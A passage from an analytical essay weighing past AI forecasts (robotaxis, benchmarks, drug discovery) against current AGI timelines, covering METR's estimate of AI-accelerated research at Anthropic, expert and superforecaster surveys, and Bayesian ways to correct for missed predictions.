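A company could show that its cars fail less than once per million miles by driving 100 of them 30,000 miles each without a failure. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 4.7 million miles in total instead of 3 million. If its engineers then rewrite the software, it has to decide whether the old miles still count. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles for deaths comes from the same calculation. Even if the model in the RADAR study had made no mistakes on its 300 patients, that result would only just have ruled out a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 per million.

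The rule also assumes that failures are independent. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, according to a company statement that Brooks quotes. But the cars sent staff more requests for confirmation than they could handle, because Waymo had set up the procedure when its fleet was smaller. A few cars could have driven millions of miles without revealing that fault.

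This explains much of the long gap between a driverless prototype and a driverless service. It explains less about drugs, because their failures are common. About two thirds of the drugs that enter phase 2 trials fail at that stage.

### Fast and cheap checking

If a computer can check each answer, a system can be useful even if nearly all its answers are wrong. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. After 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one proof is correct, and a proof checker can identify it. This approach doesn't work for choosing a patient's treatment, because a doctor can't try 300 treatments and keep the one that works.

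Checking also lets AI learn from its mistakes. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Carmakers also used each round of driving to improve the next, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly they could expand each round. A drug company may likewise wait years for the result of one trial.

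The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit depends on how much a system learns from each example. That is a fair objection to any fixed limit, but it doesn't justify the promises of the 2010s, because the systems of that time needed far more examples than a teenager does.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to other work because the tasks tested are easy to check. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work, which depends on context. Errors may matter too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that AI research assistants have been more useful than shopping agents because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

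AI improved quickly at mathematics and programming because answers in those fields are easy to check. This does not explain why forecasters failed to expect the improvement, since they could have taken easy checking into account. Steinhardt's forecasters probably missed it because they had almost no trend to go on, whereas the people who forecast 2025 scores had seen recent progress and came close on two of the benchmarks.

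Progress on some tasks was slower than forecast even though the results are easy to check. Scores on the software test SWE-bench Verified, which is easy to check automatically, fell short of the forecasts in 2025. Laundry robots also came late, although anyone can see whether a shirt is folded. A robot has to handle a real shirt on every attempt, so how hard it is to make an attempt seems to matter as much as how hard it is to check the result.

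### Law, liability and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and they expect its effects to be profound. They argue that AI helps or harms people when someone uses it, and that better models can't remove most of the obstacles to widespread use, such as habits, organisations and laws. They therefore expect the effects to be gradual even if AI improves rapidly.

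Proponents of this view say that a disappointing model isn't evidence for it and a breakthrough isn't evidence against it. Test scores therefore can't settle the argument, and only evidence about how people use AI can.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, which they attribute largely to safety, since simple models are easier to vet. They also cite the sepsis program, but hospitals had adopted it widely before an outside test revealed its failures.

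The two camps disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. They also cite a survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The 12% and 76% figures very likely cover different doctors or different uses, and neither measures whether patients benefited.

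Regulation slows some products. Gans points to a rule that requires companies to get new approval when they retrain an approved diagnostic model, which makes improving the product expensive. Hospitals also create obstacles. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, which re-examines 12 published deployments of clinical AI, attributes these to hospitals leaving some decisions vague, such as who must act on a warning and who answers for a mistake. Staff then dismiss the alerts or work around them, even when the model is accurate.

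Law explains much less of the delay in other fields. No regulator stops chemists from making the crystals on GNoME's list, and the AI-designed drugs that failed in phase 2 mostly failed because they didn't help patients. Musk missed his dates mostly because Tesla did not yet have a car that could drive safely by itself.

### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blamed bad predictions on people who confuse different speeds.

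| Process | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks, about 60 years from early models to language models |
| Hype spreads | Very fast | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses, none in mid-2025 and nearly everywhere a year later |
| A finished product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
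| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes |

He adds that once a technology works in the laboratory, there is often a "gold rush" in which major improvements arrive every six months or so. This could explain why people underestimate test scores, if they expect the slow pace of early research to continue during a gold rush, and why others promise products too soon, if they expect them to spread at the gold-rush pace.

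Arithmetic supports Brooks on cars. Waymo drives about 0.006% of the miles that Americans drive. If that share doubled every year, it would take 13 years to reach half. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year over eight years, a rate that Brooks, in his January scorecard, calls very high for a complex technology. At that rate, Waymo would need 28 years to reach half.

Brooks's figures for software are less convincing. He chose the examples himself, and he doesn't measure whether adoption is speeding up. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he dismissed this as the "this time is different" mistake, though data could settle the question. In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Many of them may use it only lightly, but forecasters also underestimated how much customers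 would pay AI companies in 2025. That spending is a form of adoption that came early, which is evidence against any general rule that adoption comes late.

### AI inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project argues that slow adoption by hospitals and governments may not matter much, because the most eager users set the pace, and the most important of these are the AI companies. They know the technology, face little regulation of their internal work and can use a new model as soon as it exists. If AI speeds up their research enough, they could build systems that overcome the obstacles to adoption elsewhere. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, likewise expect companies to deploy the most advanced systems internally first.

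Some evidence now supports the first part of this argument. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

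Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", roughly a doubling of the pace. This acceleration would sustain itself only if each improvement in AI led to another at least as large. If a 10% improvement speeds up research enough to yield a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total never exceeds 20%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found in a rough calculation that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening.

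Anthropic's case suggests that AI can change a company's work quickly where there are few barriers to adoption. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where fast progress would also be expected because the answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI may get better at research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work. Narayanan argues that the effects on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies.

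### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the cases so far fit several explanations at once. Robotaxis, for example, could have come late because they have many parts, must almost never fail, can't learn safely by crashing, or need a permit. Cases where the explanations lead to different predictions would be more useful evidence.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
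|---|---|
| Who makes the forecasts | People with nothing to sell predict product dates about right on average |
| Many steps | Products with more steps slip further, even in unregulated fields |
| Rare failures | Products that can tolerate mistakes arrive on time, and those that can't arrive late |
| Cheap checking | AI improves slowly at messy work, even inside AI companies |
| Law and slow adoption | Use rises sharply soon after a rule changes |

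The expert panel's robotaxi forecasts will test the selection explanation. If the experts' forecast of 7.3% for 2027 proves far too high, as seems likely, executives' incentives can't be the reason for the error. A change in Medicare's payment rules would test the legal explanation. If hospitals could bill for scans read by AI alone and still had a radiologist read every scan, the payment rules could not have been the main obstacle.

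In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan identify observations that would change Narayanan's mind. One is an AI that learns mostly from games and simulations and then does well at open-ended tasks in the real world. Another is an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He expects costs to fall, so he would consider the harder problem, reliability, solved. He would also substantially change his views if AI companies began letting their systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. METR's estimate of research speed doesn't show whether companies have begun doing this.

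## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Current forecasts of transformative AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The record of narrower forecasts could justify moving these dates in either direction, because AI products usually arrived later than predicted, while test scores and mathematical results arrived earlier. How big the correction should be depends on what each forecast predicts and why the past forecasts were wrong.

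### Current dates and what they mean

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for its latest forecasts of when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

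Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Given that assumption, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held all these views would put the overall chance at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That chance would reach 50% only around 2057, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts' forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

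The group behind AI 2027 expects far faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human research team and no AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

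By 2025, Metaculus forecasts of general AI had moved from about 50 years away to about five, even on a question that requires the AI to have skill with robots, according to Sarma and colleagues. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also all predicted AGI within five years by the time *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out. Google DeepMind's safety researchers were more careful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it "plausible" that powerful AI will exist by 2030, a statement that no outcome can prove wrong.

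| Who | What AI must do | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Product | 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Product | 2047, if this century |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Capability | 2047 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Pass a fixed set of tests, including one with a robot | Capability | About 2030 |
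| DeepMind researchers, 2025 | Match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Capability | "Plausible" by 2030 |
| Laboratory heads, by April 2025 | Reach AGI, which each defines differently | Unclear | By about 2030 |
| AI 2027 group, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability | 35 to 65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI 2027 group requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet it expects this decades sooner than the panel expects AGI. The panel sets a cost limit and requires a commercial product, which could explain a few years of the difference but not twenty. Sarma and colleagues also find that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

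The table gives no dates for adoption, which transformative AI requires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's predictions for a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median expert predicted that advanced economies would grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. An economy growing at 5% doubles in 14 years instead of 35, which would be a large change, but it would come two decades after the AI that made it possible.

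The panelists sounded less cautious when asked to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity ranks at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave an average 35% chance of level 9 or above, which is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the panel's median answers. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many panelists seem to think AI could transform society before it can do every office job.

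### How much missed promises should count

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a probability:

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Take someone who gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035 (a short timeline). The prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If optimists' past misses were twice as likely under long timelines as under short ones, the ratio is 1/2, so the odds fall to 0.21 and the probability to 18%. If the misses were equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%.

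| The evidence is | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as likely if timelines are long | 1/5 | 8% |
| Twice as likely if timelines are long | 1/2 | 18% |
| Equally likely either way | 1 | 30% |
| Twice as likely if timelines are short | 2 | 46% |

The argument over track records is therefore about how much more likely a failed prediction is if AGI is far off than if it is near. Tesla would almost certainly have broken its promises even if AGI were coming in 2032, because nobody knew in 2017 how to build a car that could drive safely on its own. Suppose that any one of Musk's promises had a 98% chance of failing if AGI is far off and a 90% chance if it is near. One miss then lowers a 30% probability that AGI is near only to 28%.

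Twenty-eight missed predictions would lower the forecast probability to 4% if they were independent, but most of them depended on the same unsolved problem. If their correlation is 0.5, they count as about two independent misses, and the probability falls to 27%. Even the longest list of failed promises in the record can therefore leave the forecast nearly unchanged.

Anyone arguing for a larger correction has to explain why the earlier forecasts missed. If self-driving cars came late because rare situations are hard to handle, and office work is also full of rare situations, the delay is evidence about when AGI will arrive. If a product came late because a regulator was slow, the delay is evidence about adoption, but almost none about what AI will be able to do. Forecasters have to decide between such explanations before they can derive a likelihood ratio from a hit rate.

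Adjusting forecasts for this record also risks counting the same evidence twice. Most people who give AGI a 30% chance by 2035 have heard of Tesla's missed dates and have probably already allowed for them.

The correction hardly matters for some decisions. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely they are. A government that would prepare for a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 would presumably also prepare for an 18% chance.

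### Stretching the promised horizon

A simpler correction is to multiply a forecaster's horizon by the ratio of actual to predicted time in similar cases. In November 2017 General Motors said it would launch a robotaxi service within 25 months, but it took 55, or 2.2 times as long. Applying the same multiplier to the laboratory heads' five-year forecast, counted from early 2025, would put AGI in 2036.

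| Earlier forecast | Horizon | Time taken | Factor | Current forecast after the same correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2017: robotaxi service | 25 months | 55 months | 2.2 | Laboratory heads: 2036 |
| Simon, 1957: chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 | Laboratory heads: 2045 |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 20 months | Over 92 months | Over 4.6 | Laboratory heads: after 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2016: Putnam contest | 34 years | 9 years | 0.3 | Expert panel: 2032 |
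| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold | 13 years | 3 years | 0.2 | Superforecasters: 2031 |

The last two rows apply the method to people who were too pessimistic. After correction, the cautious panel expects AGI before the laboratory heads do, which makes it hard to settle on a single rule. The results depend almost entirely on which past forecasts one treats as similar. The first three rows draw mostly on forecasts about products and the last two on forecasts about tests, and the panel's definition of AGI has features of both.

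Unmet promises give only a lower bound on the delay. Musk's million robotaxis have already taken 4.6 times as long as he predicted, and that factor will keep rising until they exist.

Suppose someone made five promises five years ago, each due within a year. Three came true, after two, three and four years, and two are still unmet. The kept promises took 3 times as long as predicted on average, but this figure is too low because it leaves out the slowest cases. Counting the unmet promises as 5 raises the average to 3.8, which is still too low unless both come true today. If either never comes true, the average is undefined. The median is safer because it is 4 whatever happens to the last two promises, which have both already taken longer than that.

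No one can yet measure the full delay for any AGI forecast, because AGI has not arrived. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. It has now been 66 years, so the total will be at least 3.3 times his estimate.

The AI 2027 group has applied a milder version of the method to its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%.

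### Whom to discount

The case for distrusting the optimists rests on more than Musk's record. Simon, the carmakers and Hassabis all knew their fields well and still named dates that were too early. Laboratory heads have as much to gain from early dates as car companies had. The panel's definition of AGI also resembles a plan with many steps, because AI must be ready in every occupation and the hardest one sets the date. If AI had a 95% chance of being ready on schedule in each of 20 occupations, independently, it would have only a 36% chance of being ready in all of them. An executive who watches AI write excellent code could easily overlook this effect.

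The AI 2027 group has also made a forecast that was too early. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

However, AI companies know more about software and mathematics than about traffic or clinical trials, and their forecasts about software and mathematics have done better. Hassabis's remark about a Millennium Prize problem was nearly right, although one remark is weak evidence when people remember it because it was nearly right. But in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* noted that some respected company researchers were still repeating their early dates for automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that outsiders who ignored such warnings had no right to be surprised seven months later, when METR reported an acceleration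 at Anthropic.

The pessimists' errors are harder to blame on publicity, and they continue. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted scores on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% within weeks, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

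That case is less dramatic than it looks, since 33% meant five problems out of 15 and earlier models had solved three between them. More generally, nearly all the pessimists' large errors concern work that a computer or an answer key can check. The same panel has probably been too optimistic about robotaxis. Its members have also begun to correct themselves. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, on the scale that ranks electricity at 8. Moving the panelists' dates much earlier because of their old mistakes would partly repeat a correction they have already made.

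### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The 2022 tournament gives little support for settling disagreements about transformative AI by adopting the timelines of the most accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This suggests that accuracy over two or three years is not a reason to trust either the higher or the lower estimates more.

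The finding is real but limited. It concerns beliefs about catastrophe, and two people can agree on when AGI will come while disagreeing about whether it will be dangerous. The test was also weak. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and luck in the accuracy scores shrinks whatever correlation exists:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

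If the true correlation were 0.4 but only a tenth of the variation reflected skill, the correlation measured in the tournament would be about 0.13, too small to detect. A share that low is plausible because few of the 38 questions were about AI. The institute says only that short-run accuracy provides limited evidence "so far".

Questions that resolve in 2030 may help settle the disagreement, though perhaps only if AI advances quickly. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, that outcome will have been nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. If he doesn't, it will have been only about 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'. We learn very little about who is right from most years without AGI, which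 is one reason the disagreement has lasted so long.

### A correction for each threshold

The remaining option is to correct each forecast according to what it counts as success, rather than whether the forecaster is an optimist or a pessimist. Forecast dates for tasks that are easy to check would move earlier, and those for products and widespread use would move later. This option fits the record best, because the same people often erred in opposite directions on different kinds of question.

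If the past record is a guide, a superhuman programmer before 2030 is more likely than the panel's benchmark forecasts suggest, and a transformed economy by 2035 is less likely than laboratory heads suggest. The record is least useful for the panel's AGI question, because "every occupation" includes both programming and work in which success is hard to define.

The approach also assumes that the gap between thresholds will persist. If AI takes over AI research, better systems might soon learn to do the work that now delays products, and a delay measured on self-driving cars in the 2010s would be a poor guide to later ones. A sorted track record cannot rule this out, because every case in it comes from a time when people did nearly all the research.

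### The speed-up at Anthropic

For this reason, a direct measurement of how fast AI is improving could outweigh any track record. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Months earlier, Sarma and colleagues had singled out AI's effect on AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains, so METR's measure was not chosen after the fact to justify short timelines.

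Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress is more dramatic than it sounds. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes half and AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computers takes nine times as much work,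 because the pace grows with the square root of the work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much work, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits. But such reports can be too high, because people who use AI also do tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

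METR's estimate changed the AI 2027 group's dates more than any other evidence. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the three, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November the group estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of that result at less than 4%. Several simple extrapolations then pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent confirmations.

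The group pushed its dates back in 2025, then brought them forward in April 2026. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from early 2032 to mid-2030 in that April revision, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November he expected the harder milestone, a superhuman researcher, in 2027. Forecasters should respond to surprising evidence, but a date that moves by more than two years in seven months has a wide margin of error.

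How surprising the evidence is depends on which estimate one uses. The 1.7 comes from crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration in METR's estimate of 1.9 (0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7). When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was only 1.4, and the same calculation gives about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so the lower figure is hardly surprising. METR suggests that its two estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

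The shift to reasoning models could also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so more than half of METR's baseline period came before it. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration now are redacted.

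Revenue growth, which the AI 2027 group began using in August, has a similar weakness. Todd (2026) shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, combined growth would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

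The benchmarks also favour work with clear answers. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's later tests. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

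Bayes' rule shows how much these doubts matter. The speed-up is evidence for short timelines only if people with longer timelines would have given it an even smaller probability than Kokotajlo's model did, as they presumably would have. If such a speed-up is four times as likely when timelines are short, it raises a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 to 63%. If the optimists' missed promises are half as likely when timelines are short, including them lowers the chance to 46%. If the true speed-up is much smaller and only 1.5 times as likely when timelines are short, the chance after including the missed promises is 24%.

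If METR's finding is roughly right, it should count for more than a decade of robotaxi delays, because it measures the process that short timelines depend on. But outsiders have good reason to discount it somewhat because of the redactions.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

The expectations of people who work at an AI company might reflect knowledge that outsiders lack. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

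These percentages, like those for the panel's rapid scenario, are shares of people, so 91% is not the staff's estimate of the chance of a discovery.

Some of the gap probably comes from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said a task suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, reports that the two groups broadly agreed about what AI can do today. Both groups also linked AI's ability to do their own jobs with higher unemployment in much the same way. The staff therefore seem to differ from the public mainly in how much progress they expect, and they see unreleased models before anyone else does.

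AI company staff would probably be optimistic even if they had no special knowledge. People who believe in fast progress are more likely to join an AI company, and employees who own shares in it gain if others also come to expect fast progress. The survey can't separate these influences from knowledge. Doing so would require comparing the same staff's record of earlier forecasts with that of similar engineers elsewhere.

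How AI capabilities will affect the economy is even less certain. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, median implied US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. At 17.1%, the economy would double in less than four and a half years. The expert panel expected only 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050, even after rapid AI progress. Few members of the public can have had 5.4% growth in mind, so these figures depend heavily on how the model converts time saved at work into output.

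The question about a Nobel-level discovery will also be hard to resolve. AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so someone could argue that AI had passed the test before the survey began. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a month after Anthropic published the results, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Nobel committees often wait decades to honour a discovery, so in 2030 someone other than a committee will have to decide whether a discovery is good enough.
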